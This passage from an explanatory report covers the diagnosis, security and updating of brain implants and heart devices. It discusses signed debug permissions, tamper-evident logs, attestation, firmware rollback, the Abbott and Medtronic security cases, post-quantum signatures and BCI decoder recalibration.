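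In their work, the stronger of two example spikes from one electrode was still detectable when the circuit kept one sample in four, but the weaker one disappeared when it kept fewer than one in three. An engineer who sees only the implant's output can't tell a missed spike from a cell that never fired, and may mistake noise that crosses the threshold for a spike. Wang and colleagues accept total detection errors of 5% for conventional decoders and 10% for more tolerant ones. Those error rates may be fine for moving a cursor, but the engineer could be looking for the very spikes that were missed. Anyone reading the data also needs to know the threshold and sampling rate in use at the time, or a change of settings will look like a change in the brain.

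Thresholding also discards the shapes of spikes, which help distinguish types of cell, as well as slow fluctuations and brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity. The compressed data that remains is more sensitive to transmission errors. Sen and colleagues say that raw spike data can tolerate one wrong bit in 10,000 to a million, but compressed data can tolerate only about one in a billion, so a poor radio link can by itself cause strange decoder inputs.

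An engineer can still get raw data from a few electrodes or for a short period. One N1 electrode produces 200,000 bits per second, so the radio could carry five electrodes live. The implant could also store one second of data from all 1,024 electrodes, which would take 25.6 megabytes of memory, and send it over the next three and a half minutes. That delay is acceptable for a fault report, although a cursor has to respond within about 50 milliseconds to feel natural. Either method would take up the whole radio link, so the user might be unable to use the cursor during the transfer. For an intermittent fault, the implant could keep recording over the same one-second block of memory and save it only when an error occurred. These methods work only if the designers provided the memory and the commands before surgery.

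### Test ports and temporary permission to debug

In the factory, engineers can inspect nearly everything in a device through test ports, which are electrical contacts on the circuit board that give direct access to the processor. One common type, JTAG, lets an engineer pause the processor, read or change its memory and load new code. Another, UART, carries text messages that the software prints as it runs. Both can bypass the logins and roles that protect the device in use.

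The FDA recommends disabling debugging ports, or restricting access to them, before delivery. This matters even for a sealed implant, because an attacker who can't attach a wire to a board inside someone's skull can still buy a used programmer or home monitor, or get hold of an explanted device, and study it at leisure. Keys or flaws found in one unit may give access to others. Some designs may also offer the port's functions by radio, for engineers' convenience. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe functions that are built in but switched off, and to give assurance that nobody can activate or misuse them.

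Permanently closing every port leaves no way to investigate a fault that appears in only one patient. A compromise is a signed debugging permission, a small file that an engineer requests from the manufacturer. It names one implant and the functions it opens, for example reading the fault memory and recording two seconds from electrodes 200 to 215. It also contains a fresh random number from the implant, so that nobody can reuse the permission. The implant checks the manufacturer's digital signature, opens those functions and closes them after, say, 20 minutes. It should count those minutes from when it opens the functions rather than use a clock time, because its clock may be wrong after a flat battery.

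Such a permission should normally allow reading only. Pausing the processor to step through the code is routine on a workbench, but in a brain stimulator it could interrupt treatment. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue permissions for every implant of that model. Requiring a physical action beside the patient, as for other risky commands, would limit the damage.

Engineers can do much of the debugging on another machine. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep the debuggers, emulators and complete build systems they used for each product. With these tools and a recording from the patient, an engineer can run the same firmware on a bench unit, feed it the same signals and pause it as often as necessary. An implant designed to last a decade or more may well outlast the computers those tools ran on, so keeping the tools usable takes ongoing work.

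### Logs that expose later edits

An event log is a dated list of what happened to the device, such as restarts, changed settings, failed logins and updates. It takes up little space. A hundred events a day at 100 bytes each add up to 10 kilobytes a day, which a 1-megabit-per-second radio can send in under a tenth of a second.

An intruder who can change the settings may also be able to delete the record of having done so. A chain of hashes makes this detectable. A hash is the short fingerprint that digital signatures also rely on. The implant computes the hash of its first log entry and attaches it to the second entry, then computes the hash of that combination and attaches it to the third, and so on:

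*h*₁ = H(entry 1), *h*₂ = H(entry 2 + *h*₁), *h*₃ = H(entry 3 + *h*₂)

If someone later edits entry 2, *h*₂ no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

An intruder with full control of the implant can recompute the whole hash chain, so someone else must hold a recent hash that the intruder can't change. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so the user's phone could send one to the clinic every hour even when the full log has to wait. The clinic's copy would also reveal whether someone had deleted the newest entries, since a shortened chain is still consistent. Events since the last copy remain unprotected, and the chain can't show that an entry was true when the implant wrote it.

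The FDA warns manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks, an older kind of checksum, for security. These checks catch accidental damage from electrical noise, but an attacker can easily alter a file so that the checksum still matches.

### Checking the installed code from a distance

Malicious firmware can report any version number the engineer expects to see. Remote attestation, a technique from ordinary computing, provides better evidence. It depends on a small protected part of the chip that holds a secret signing key, which the main firmware can neither read nor change. A check would go like this:

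1. The manufacturer's server sends the implant a random number that it has never used before.
2. The protected part computes a hash of the installed code.
3. It signs the hash and the random number together and sends them back, usually through the user's phone.
4. The server verifies the signature with the implant's public key, confirms that the number is the one it just sent, and looks up the hash in its list of released versions.

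The fresh number stops compromised firmware from replaying an old reply. Without the protected part, the evidence that the firmware is intact would come from the firmware itself. The phone can't forge a reply, although it can block one.

A successful check proves that the implant holds a particular version of the code, but not that the version is safe. If the manufacturer released firmware with a bug that pushes every cursor to the left, each affected implant would pass. The hash also covers only the stored code at one moment, so the check can miss an attacker who exploits a flaw to alter only the working memory while the program runs. The FDA recommends verifying the integrity of code during execution too, which is harder.

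In a stimulator, the measurement has to include the settings as well as the code, because genuine firmware can deliver a harmful current if the settings are wrong. In a BCI, the decoder needs its own check on the outside computer. Each decoder is fitted to one person, so the manufacturer has to record a new hash every time it changes. If an implant doesn't reply, it may be compromised, or its owner may be somewhere without a signal, such as a lift.

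An attestation reply does at least reveal nothing about the user's brain. Most of the other evidence an engineer might want is more personal.

### What the diagnosis costs in privacy

The amount of data doesn't reliably indicate how much it reveals. Impedance readings reveal little about a person's thoughts, but a speech decoder's output is a transcript of what the user said, possibly including sentences they decided not to send. At 60 words a minute, an hour of transcript takes up about 20 kilobytes, so a radio too slow to send raw signals out of the body can still send all of it.

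Besides helping with repairs, recordings can be used to train AI models. Participants in Neuralink's trials have streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural data, including over 9,000 from the first participant, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The company used the data to train a general AI model of brain signals. A Kannada-language article from ETV Bharat (2026) quotes the company as saying that some users now calibrate for 10 minutes a week instead of 10 minutes a day. In one experiment, Neuralink took a model from one participant, kept 99% of its learned values fixed, and found that it outperformed another participant's existing decoder. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model* reports that Synchron plans to train a similar model on recordings from its implants.

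Users do benefit, but people in a trial expect to be studied, whereas a customer who sends in a recording to get a cursor repaired may not expect it to be used to train a product. Deleting the file later would not remove what a model had already learned from it. Consent to a repair should therefore be separate from consent to training, and it should set a date by which the engineer will delete the recording.

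The FDA's cybersecurity review is unlikely to settle this, because the agency's guidance generally doesn't treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety or effectiveness. It leaves protecting that information to other laws, such as the US health-privacy law HIPAA.

Engineers can often get better evidence from less private data. They could ask the man with the drifting cursor to aim at ten targets on the screen while they record. They would then know what he was trying to do at every moment, which they wouldn't learn from a week of recordings of his ordinary life, and they wouldn't see his messages. This works less well for faults that appear only twice a month.

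### Continuous monitoring and the user's own access

Continuous monitoring is best at catching rare faults, and it shows what was normal before a fault began. It also drains the battery, keeps a network connection open and builds up a long record of the user's life. Monitoring only during sessions that the user starts reduces these problems, but the fault may not occur during a session.

Schroder and colleagues favour letting patients switch the wireless connection on and off, arguing that a BCI needs one only when it transfers data or changes settings. But a BCI that controls a cursor transfers data whenever it is in use, so it needs the connection for all of that time. Its user could still turn off the internet connection and keep the short-range link to a computer in the room, if the decoder runs on that computer and not on a distant server.

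Storage can make the choice less stark. Sen and colleagues describe epilepsy monitors under the scalp that store recordings and upload them periodically, which works because nobody needs the data immediately. A BCI could keep a log and a few seconds of signal around each error, and release them only when the user opened a session. It could send battery and temperature readings and error counts every day, since they are small and reveal little about the brain. The FDA also recommends that devices notify users of malfunctions and unusual behaviour, which an implant can do through the user's phone without sending anything to the manufacturer.

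Users may want to read the data themselves, to get a second opinion or to find out whether a fault began before or after an update. Schroder and colleagues would let patients grant read-only access to others and remove devices they no longer trust. Giving users full copies has drawbacks. A harmless change in impedance may frighten someone who doesn't know the normal range, and a copy on a home laptop is easier to steal. A paralysed user may also need a carer to open the files, who would then see the data. These drawbacks justify clear displays and secure storage, but hardly justify withholding the data altogether.

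Even a complete copy contains only the data that left the implant. If reading the raw signals requires a debugging permission that only the manufacturer can sign, the user needs the company's agreement to get them, even to show that the company's own update caused a fault.

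## Installing new software without surgery

Once an engineer has traced a fault to the firmware, the manufacturer has to replace that firmware while a patient depends on it. Worn devices are easier to replace entirely. In 2019, Medtronic recalled 11 insulin pump models because no update could fix a security flaw in them, and patients waited for replacements, as Menon recounts in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026). Replacing an implant would require an operation for every patient. Updating its software avoids surgery, but an update can itself break the implant. Nearly all the published figures on how often this happens come from pacemakers and defibrillators.

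### One update, step by step

Suppose a DBS implant runs version 6 of its firmware, which has a security flaw, and the manufacturer has written version 7. Small computers that are hard to reach often update in the sequence below, though individual implants differ.

Engineers first build version 7 and test it on bench units of every hardware revision that patients still have. They also repeat the old tests, because fixing one fault can bring back another. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider issuing security patches separately from feature releases, which means each patch contains less new code that could fail.

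A closely guarded machine then signs the release. Several parties could share control of the signing key so that no single company could issue firmware alone. The FDA recommends that the signature cover the version number as well as the code. Otherwise, somebody could relabel a genuine copy of version 6 as version 8, and the implant would accept it as an upgrade. The signature offers no protection if an intruder altered the code before the machine signed it.

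The clinic's tablet now contacts the implant and sends a short signed description of the release: the implant model it fits, its version number, its length and its hash. The implant verifies the signature and compares the version number with the lowest one it will accept, so it can reject a forged or outdated release before using battery power to receive the whole file. It should also not start the update if the battery is too low to finish.

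The implant has two memory areas, each big enough for a complete copy of the firmware. Version 6 keeps running from the first area while the implant receives version 7 in pieces and stores them in the second. When the last piece arrives, the implant checks the whole file against the signed hash. The spare area takes up room on the chip, and the FDA warns manufacturers that they will probably need extra storage and processing capacity for future updates.

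Next, the bootloader, a small program that ordinary updates never change, marks version 7 as on trial and restarts the implant. The bootloader selects which memory area to run at each start. A timer called a *watchdog* restarts the implant unless the software keeps resetting the timer. If version 7 hangs, the watchdog restarts the implant, and the bootloader goes back to version 6 because the trial was never confirmed.

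To pass the trial, version 7 has to read the patient's settings, measure the electrodes and deliver pulses of the right strength. It must also complete an authenticated exchange with the tablet. This last test matters most, because an implant that stimulates perfectly but can no longer use its radio can never receive a correction. The bootloader makes version 7 permanent only after it passes all these tests.

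| Step | If the power fails | If radio contact fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building, testing and signing | Engineers start again; no implant is at risk | No radio involved |
| Sending the signed description | Version 6 restarts when power returns | The tablet sends the description again |
| Filling the spare memory | Version 6 is untouched; the implant discards or completes the partial copy | Version 6 keeps running; the tablet later sends the missing pieces |
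| Checking the whole file | The implant repeats the check | The check continues without the radio |
| Trial start | Version 6 restarts, because version 7 has no confirmation | Version 7 runs for a set time, then the implant returns to version 6 |
| Confirmation | A half-written confirmation counts as none, so version 6 restarts | The tablet may not know the outcome and has to read the version number at the next contact |

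A flat battery stops the stimulation whichever version is installed, so the table describes only what happens to the software. The settings need protection too. If version 7 stores them in a new format, the implant must also keep a copy in the old format so that version 6 can read them if it is restored.

An implant with room for only one copy of its firmware has to erase the old version before it can write the new one, so it needs a simpler circuit to treat the patient during the update. For a pacemaker, a steady beat is enough for a few minutes. A brain stimulator has no setting that works for everyone, because the right contacts and pulse strength differ from patient to patient, and a tremor can return within minutes of switching the stimulator off. A BCI that only records can stop during the update, provided that its user has another way to call for help.

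### Going back to an old version

A digital signature of this kind doesn't expire, so the signature on version 6 will still verify in ten years, long after the flaw is widely known. If the implant checked only signatures, an attacker could install version 6 and exploit the flaw. The implant therefore stores its lowest acceptable version number in a counter that can only increase, and raises it to 7 once version 7 has proved reliable.

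But some faults take three weeks to appear. If version 7 mistimes its pulses during sleep, the doctor will want to restore version 6 immediately, but the implant will reject it. The automatic return during the trial avoids this conflict because the implant has not yet raised the lowest version number it accepts.

Extending the trial makes recovery easier but leaves the flaw exploitable for longer. A month may be reasonable for an update that adds a feature, but far too long for one that fixes a flaw attackers are already exploiting. An attacker could also keep an implant on version 6 indefinitely by jamming the radio during every confirmation. Logging each failed trial and notifying the user would at least make the repeated failures visible.

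The FDA advises manufacturers to forbid rollbacks unless one is absolutely necessary for safety, and to log any that happen. For these cases it suggests that the manufacturer sign new metadata, in effect a separate permission to downgrade, but it doesn't prescribe a format. Like the permission for debugging, a sensible downgrade permission would be valid for one implant and one use. It would also name the exact step, such as from version 7 to version 6. An attacker with an old copy of version 6 then couldn't install it without such a permission.

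The manufacturer could instead reissue the old code as version 8 with the security fix added. This is cleaner, but testing takes time, and a patient who is getting the wrong pulses can't wait. In the meantime, a doctor could restore version 6 and switch off the implant's long-range radio, which makes the old flaw harder to reach. Abbott offered a similar compromise in 2018 for defibrillators that couldn't accept new firmware. Doctors could disable the devices' radio communication, according to Menon.

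### The Abbott pacemakers

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on security flaws in heart implants from St. Jude Medical, now part of Abbott. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that someone could alter a patient's home transmitter and use it to reprogram the implant, drain its battery or cause wrong pacing and shocks. The manufacturer patched the transmitters first, and the patch installed itself on any that patients kept plugged in and connected, according to Fornell (2017), in *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude's Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*.

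The implants took longer. On August 29, the FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) announced new firmware for the pacemakers, about 465,000 of which were in use in the United States. It requires any device that communicates with the pacemaker to show that it is authorized. An outside security firm verified that the new firmware addressed the flaws, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017).

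Patients had to visit a clinic to get this update, as Fornell notes in *Abbott, St. Jude Medical Fixes Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of its Pacemakers, ICDs* (2017). The process took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode, pacing the heart at 67 beats a minute. It then returned to its earlier settings. For patients whose hearts hardly beat without a pacemaker, Abbott advised updating only where staff had temporary pacing and a replacement generator at hand, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

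Abbott also told doctors how often it expected the update to go wrong. It based these rates on its experience with earlier firmware updates, according to the security company Sophos. The last column shows how many problems would be expected at those rates if every affected US pacemaker were updated.

| Failure | Expected rate | Number if all 465,000 had the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete update, after which the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
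| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

Most of the 749 patients would have needed only a second attempt at the update. The 107 would have needed their device settings restored, which is why the FDA told clinics to print or save the settings beforehand. The 14 would probably have needed surgery.

Doctors disagreed about whether the pacemaker update was worth installing. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* quotes John Mandrola, a heart-rhythm specialist in Kentucky, who planned to discuss the update only with patients who asked. John Lando, a retired communications worker in New York, thought an attack on his pacemaker was unlikely but had the update, which took minutes, because he would "rather be safe than sorry".

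In April 2018 Abbott extended the programme to 11 families of defibrillators (Mulero, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*, 2018), covering about 350,000 more patients (Sophos, *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch*, 2018). The new firmware also made the implant vibrate if its battery began to drain abnormally fast, a known fault that could leave a patient without life-saving shocks. The FDA recommended installing it at the next regular visit, depending on what patient and doctor preferred (American Hospital Association, 2018).

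A defibrillator can't deliver shocks during its three-minute update, so Abbott's programmer withholds the update if it detects a fast heart rate, when the patient may be about to need a shock. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) describes this safeguard and reports the results of more than 406,000 pacemaker and defibrillator updates worldwide. Complications followed about 130 updates (0.032%), and most were discomfort from the backup pacing. Major harm such as fainting followed about one update (0.0002%), and about 16 patients (0.004%) had further surgery.

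*Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates* (Saxon, Varma and colleagues, 2020), published the following year, reported a similar result. Doctors had to replace 9 of 220,500 updated pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 updated defibrillators because the devices had become stuck in backup mode. That is about 1 in 24,500 for each group, a little worse than the forecast of 1 in 33,000 for complete loss of function, although a device in backup mode still paces the heart. Abbott traced the defibrillator problem to an existing fault in some units' radio hardware, which had gone unnoticed until an update relied on that hardware. It planned new programmer software to detect the fault before an update.

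Few patients had their devices updated. An earlier study by Saxon's team, which Woods, Coravos and Corman (2019) cite in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, found that 25% of patients had the pacemaker update at their next clinic visit. The 2020 figure, which includes defibrillators, was 24%. Patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to have had the update. Saxon and colleagues thought delaying it was justifiable because nobody had reported an attack on these devices.

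### A shock from the unpatched device

Waiting to install an update also carried a risk. Qian, Channels and colleagues report a case from a Virginia hospital in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*. A 56-year-old woman was sitting on her couch when her defibrillator gave her a painful shock, followed by another two hours later. Her home transmitter had received its security patch, but her implant had never received the matching firmware, despite frequent check-ups.

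The patched transmitter had connected and disconnected several times in quick succession. The old firmware treated this pattern as a possible attack and put the implant into backup mode, which replaced the patient's settings with standard ones. Her doctors had set the implant to respond to heart rates of 160 and above, but in backup mode it responded from 146. She also had a fast but seemingly harmless rhythm disturbance that could exceed the lower threshold. Qian and colleagues think this set off the shocks, but they couldn't confirm it because the implant stored no heart recordings in backup mode.

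Resets of this kind had occurred in 0.30% of about 83,000 defibrillators that used the home transmitters, or 0.19% based on worldwide sales. All occurred in devices without the new firmware. The updated version tolerates more reconnections and turns off only the radio when it detects a possible attack. After this case, the clinic called in its remaining patients, and 61 received the update without any adverse reaction.

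### When a patch is worth its risk

Let *p* be the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in this patient's implant during the rest of its life, and *A* the harm that would do. Let *q* be the chance that the update fails badly, and *F* the harm of the failure. If the patch removes the flaw completely, the update is worth its risk when

*p* × *A* > *q* × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *q* × *F*/*A*

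With Abbott's forecast, *q* is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. If the two harms were equal, *F*/*A* would be 1, and the patient should have the update if the chance of an attack is higher than *q*. With the replacement rate doctors later observed, the threshold is 1 in 24,500.

A failed update and an attack are rarely equally harmful. Updates are done in a clinic with a doctor present, and a failed one usually leaves the device pacing, whereas an attack could happen when the patient is alone. If an attack would be ten times as bad as a failed update, the threshold drops to about 1 in 245,000. The threshold rises again for a patient whose heart stops without pacing, because a failed update is much more dangerous for them.

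The case for patching also depends on how long the pacemaker will remain in use. One with five years left is exposed to the flaw for all five, but faces the risk of the update only once. If an attack and a failed update would do equal harm, and updates fail at the rate Abbott forecast, patching would be justified when the risk of attack exceeds 1 in 167,000 per year. For a pacemaker due for replacement in six months, the threshold rises to 1 in 17,000 per year, and the replacement will come with the corrected firmware.

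Nobody knows *p*. Abbott's figures imply that perhaps a million active devices were still running the old firmware in 2019, with no known attack on any of them. If attacks were random and independent, zero cases in a million would make a risk above about 3 in a million (roughly 1 in 330,000) unlikely for that period, which would support the doctors who waited. But attacks aren't independent, because one person with a working tool could reach many patients. The risk can therefore rise faster than clinics can update a quarter of a million people.

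The rule also leaves out the other problems that the new firmware fixes. For the defibrillators, the update prevented resets that affected at least 0.19% of devices, nearly 50 times the share that doctors had to replace after updating. Even if a reset is only a fortieth as bad as a replacement operation, preventing resets alone outweighs the risk of replacement. No one could have included the reset rate in the calculation in 2018, because it became clear only as the resets accumulated.

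These figures don't apply to brain implants. A DBS generator usually sits in the chest, so replacing it resembles replacing a pacemaker, whereas replacing a BCI built into the skull may require surgery close to the brain. A manufacturer would have to measure *q* for its own device.

### Automatic, in the clinic or with the user's approval

Automatic updates reach far more devices than updates installed in a clinic. Qian and colleagues reported that nearly 100% of active home transmitters received the automatic patch, while only about a quarter of implants received the update in a clinic. US law now requires manufacturers to issue patches for new connected devices, but a patch protects only the patients who have it installed.

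A bad automatic update also reaches nearly everyone. Manufacturers can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. If an update failed on one pacemaker in 1,000, releasing it to all 465,000 at once would cause 465 failures. A first batch of 1% would cause about five, and the company could stop there. Staging helps much less with rare faults. At a failure rate of 1 in 24,500, the first batch of 4,650 would most likely show no failures.

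Updating in a clinic puts a doctor, a programmer and emergency equipment in the room, and it prevents an attacker in another city from installing anything. But clinic visits are a burden for patients, especially paralysed people who need a vehicle and a carer for every trip. A visit also doesn't guarantee that the decision to update is carefully considered. A medical commentary described in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Pacemaker incident provides important lessons for future device security updates* criticized Abbott's software for showing clinicians an alert that started the update with a single click.

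With user-approved updates, the device can download and check the file in the background, and the user decides when to restart. The user knows things that the manufacturer doesn't, such as whether anyone else is at home. The wearer of an exoskeleton can sit down first. Someone who speaks through a BCI can wait until a carer is there in case the restart fails, but has to approve the update through the software that is about to change. People who get many such requests also tend to approve them without reading them.

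The sensible way to install an update depends on what happens if it fails. Phones and home monitors can update automatically, a recording BCI can update once its user approves, and firmware that controls stimulation should be updated in a clinic unless the flaw is urgent. Learned decoders, which may change every week, need different tests. But mixing these methods leaves parts of one system on different versions, as happened to the woman in Virginia. With three transmitter versions and four implant versions in use, there are 12 combinations to test. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess vulnerabilities separately for each version still in the field.

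### Switching off an unsafe update path

The system that delivers software updates can itself be vulnerable to attack. Medtronic had a worldwide network from which clinics' programmers downloaded new software, both for themselves and for heart implants. About 34,000 programmers of the affected models were in use, according to HIPAA Journal. The researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts found that an intruder could load them with software that didn't come from Medtronic. The programmers relied on an encrypted connection to the company's network and didn't check the origin or integrity of the files they received, according to the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards agency. Checking a digital signature on each file would have protected the programmers even when the encrypted connection didn't.

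Medtronic first published a notice about the flaws in February 2018. Further review showed that an attacker might exploit some of them remotely, and the FDA confirmed that an attacker could change how the programmer or a patient's implant worked, as Brennan reports in *FDA Warns of Cyber Vulnerability in Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices* (2018). In October, the company disconnected the programmers from the network. In its *Security bulletins* (2018), Medtronic told clinics to keep using them, since programming an implant doesn't require a network, and said that staff would bring updates on secured USB drives. The company restored the network on January 30, 2020. It knew of no attacks or harm to patients.

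Closing the network was probably right, because a fake update could have spread from one programmer to many patients. But it worked only because the programmers did their main job offline and were in clinics that Medtronic's staff could visit. A company with thousands of BCI users at home couldn't easily send someone to each one, and while the network is closed, every other software fix has to wait or be delivered by hand. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2020) told clinics they could reconnect and also announced software fixes for a separate flaw in the radio link of its defibrillators. The company had disclosed that flaw a year earlier, while the network was down.

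### Signatures that have to outlast their mathematics

Signature checks work only while nobody can forge the manufacturer's signature. Common methods such as RSA and ECDSA rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't practically solve but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. In October 2026 NIST published its final plan to deprecate these methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

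An implant placed today may still be running after both dates. NIST's plan doesn't require anyone to change it, but the FDA recommends that manufacturers choose cryptography they expect to remain strong for the device's whole service life. The dates may also move earlier. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST announced on December 3 that it would publish a faster timetable, without saying how much faster. NIST has found that past changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years, about as long as an implant lasts.

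The replacements could also weaken over time. The security of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature standards, depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack that one of its AI models had found against such problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. At the sizes the standards use, the attack would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards after its own review.

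The panel still cautioned that a better version of the attack could change its assessment. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*, the panel advised organizations to combine methods with different mathematical foundations and to design systems that let them replace a method quickly. NIST calls this ability crypto agility.

The way an implant checks software signatures can be difficult to change because designers often put the bootloader's public key and checking code in permanent memory. This prevents attackers from altering them, but it prevents the manufacturer from doing so too. On December 2 the US National Security Agency warned that firmware signatures may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It recommended leaving spare memory and processing power for later methods, according to MeriTalk's *NSA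 Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency was addressing owners of government security systems, and The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that it called the alternative "costly hardware replacement", which for an implant means surgery.

A manufacturer designing an implant now could build in two signature checks, one using ML-DSA and the other using SLH-DSA, a hash-based standard that the lattice attack doesn't affect. The implant would install firmware only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both methods. The shortest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common ECDSA signature, but a radio that carries a megabit per second can transfer it in less than a tenth of a second.

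Implants already in patients must receive the new signature method before anyone learns to forge the old signatures. The update that installs the new method has to carry an old-style signature, because that is the only kind the implant can check. Once old signatures can be forged, the implant can't tell the manufacturer's update from an attacker's. After the change, the implant must stop accepting old signatures and refuse any firmware that still trusts them, even with a downgrade permission. Since it then can't return to its earlier firmware, the manufacturer needs a second tested version that uses the new method, ready for patients in whom the first one fails.

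## Updating the AI models that work with the implant

Firmware keeps working the same way until someone changes it, but a decoder can get worse even when its code stays the same, because the brain signals it receives change. *Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks for Intracortical Neural Decoding* (2026) lists several causes. Electrodes shift slightly or develop faults, so they pick up different cells. Cells fire more or less often, and their spikes grow or shrink. Scar tissue builds up around the electrodes.

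*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, describes how a person's brain and strategy adapt to the decoder while the decoder adapts to the person. For example, in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with ALS who used a BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. At first he tried to speak aloud, but he gradually switched to moving his face silently, which tired him less. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, accuracy was above 99% with voiced speech and 96.5% with silent speech.

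His signals were fairly stable. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes still detected spikes. Card and colleagues compared the pattern of speech activity across the electrodes on different days, using a score where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance. On three of the four electrode arrays, the score stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026), in *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, reported stable results over 25 months from electrodes on the surface of another patient's brain, though they tested the decoding later, on recordings.

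*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends reporting separately how stable the signals are, how well a decoder performs without updates, and how well it performs with them. Accuracy figures for a decoder that retrains every day don't show what would happen if its manufacturer stopped supporting it.

### Recalibrating, adjusting and replacing a decoder

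In supervised recalibration, the user attempts a set of known movements or sentences, and the software adjusts the decoder until its output matches them. The intended output is certain, but the user has to stop what they are doing and often needs a technician's help. The man in Card's study spent an average of 16.9 minutes a day calibrating his first cursor decoder.

Continuous adjustment takes its data from ordinary use. After each sentence, the man could look at a button to rate the result, and the sentences he confirmed as correct became training data. Once he had produced five or six new sentences in a day, the software began fitting the speech decoder to that day's signals. It trained on about two thirds of the new sentences, mixed with sentences from three earlier days, and kept a new version only if that version did better on the remaining third. With daily adjustment, the speech decoder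 needed at most 20 prompted sentences each morning.

This check is a good safeguard, but a version can pass by luck when it is tested on only a handful of sentences. The method also depends on honest and careful ratings, because the decoder learns the mistake if a tired user or hurried carer confirms a wrong sentence.

Developers can reduce the data needed from each user by starting with a model trained on many people. Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *EDAPT*, did this and then kept adjusting the model to each user. They attribute most of the improvement to combining the two steps. *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2026) describes a more limited update that changes only the layers that translate between a day's recordings and a shared internal representation, and leaves the part that decodes movement fixed.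 This kind of update can fail in fewer ways, but it can't add a new function or fix a fault in the fixed part.

Sometimes engineers replace the whole model. Card and colleagues installed a new type of speech decoder on day 600 after surgery and a new cursor decoder on day 654.

| Measure | Old decoder | New decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration before the cursor first worked each day | 2.0 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
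| Total cursor calibration per day | 16.9 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| Median time to finalize a spoken sentence | 2.7 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

The cursor's calibration task had also changed about a month before the team introduced the new decoder, so the decoder may not be the only cause of the improvement. The team did not formally compare speech decoding accuracy before and after the switch, although they saw no temporary drop. These results come from one man whose electrodes were wired to a cart of computers. A wireless implant that discards most of its raw signal gives the decoder less data.

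### Neuralink's retracted threads

Noland Arbaugh's implant shows how much a software change can recover after a hardware failure. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports his cursor control in bits per second, a measure of how quickly and accurately he selects squares on a grid. He scored 4.6 in his first research session and later reached 8.0, while the company's engineers score about 10 with a mouse. A chart in the update shows that his daily best fell to about 2 after the threads slipped out, then returned to around 8.

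Neuralink altered the recording algorithm to respond more to the combined activity of groups of cells, improved the translation of those signals into cursor movements, and redesigned parts of the user interface. The company doesn't report how much each change helped. Arbaugh was also practising for up to eight hours on weekdays, so some of the recovery may have come from practice.

Neuralink said only that "a number of threads" had retracted. Arbaugh later said about 85% had, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. That would leave roughly ten of the 64 threads, with about 160 electrodes if they are evenly spread. He also said that his brain had shifted up to three times as far as Neuralink expected, and that the company wanted to avoid another operation. Neuralink seems to have disclosed the problem only after the Wall Street Journal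 asked about it, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'*.

For its second participant, Neuralink reduced the brain's movement during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain. The company later reported that none of that participant's threads had retracted and that Arbaugh's had stabilized. In May 2026 Arbaugh was still using his implant for many hours a day, according to GeekWeek's *Robot Neuralink zmienia chirurgię mózgu*.

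The software could restore his control because the remaining electrodes still carried enough information about the movements he intended. No decoder can recover a signal that no electrode picks up. A software repair can also hide continuing damage, because the cursor still works while the number of working electrodes keeps falling. Engineers should therefore track the number of working electrodes separately from performance.

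### Testing a model on one person

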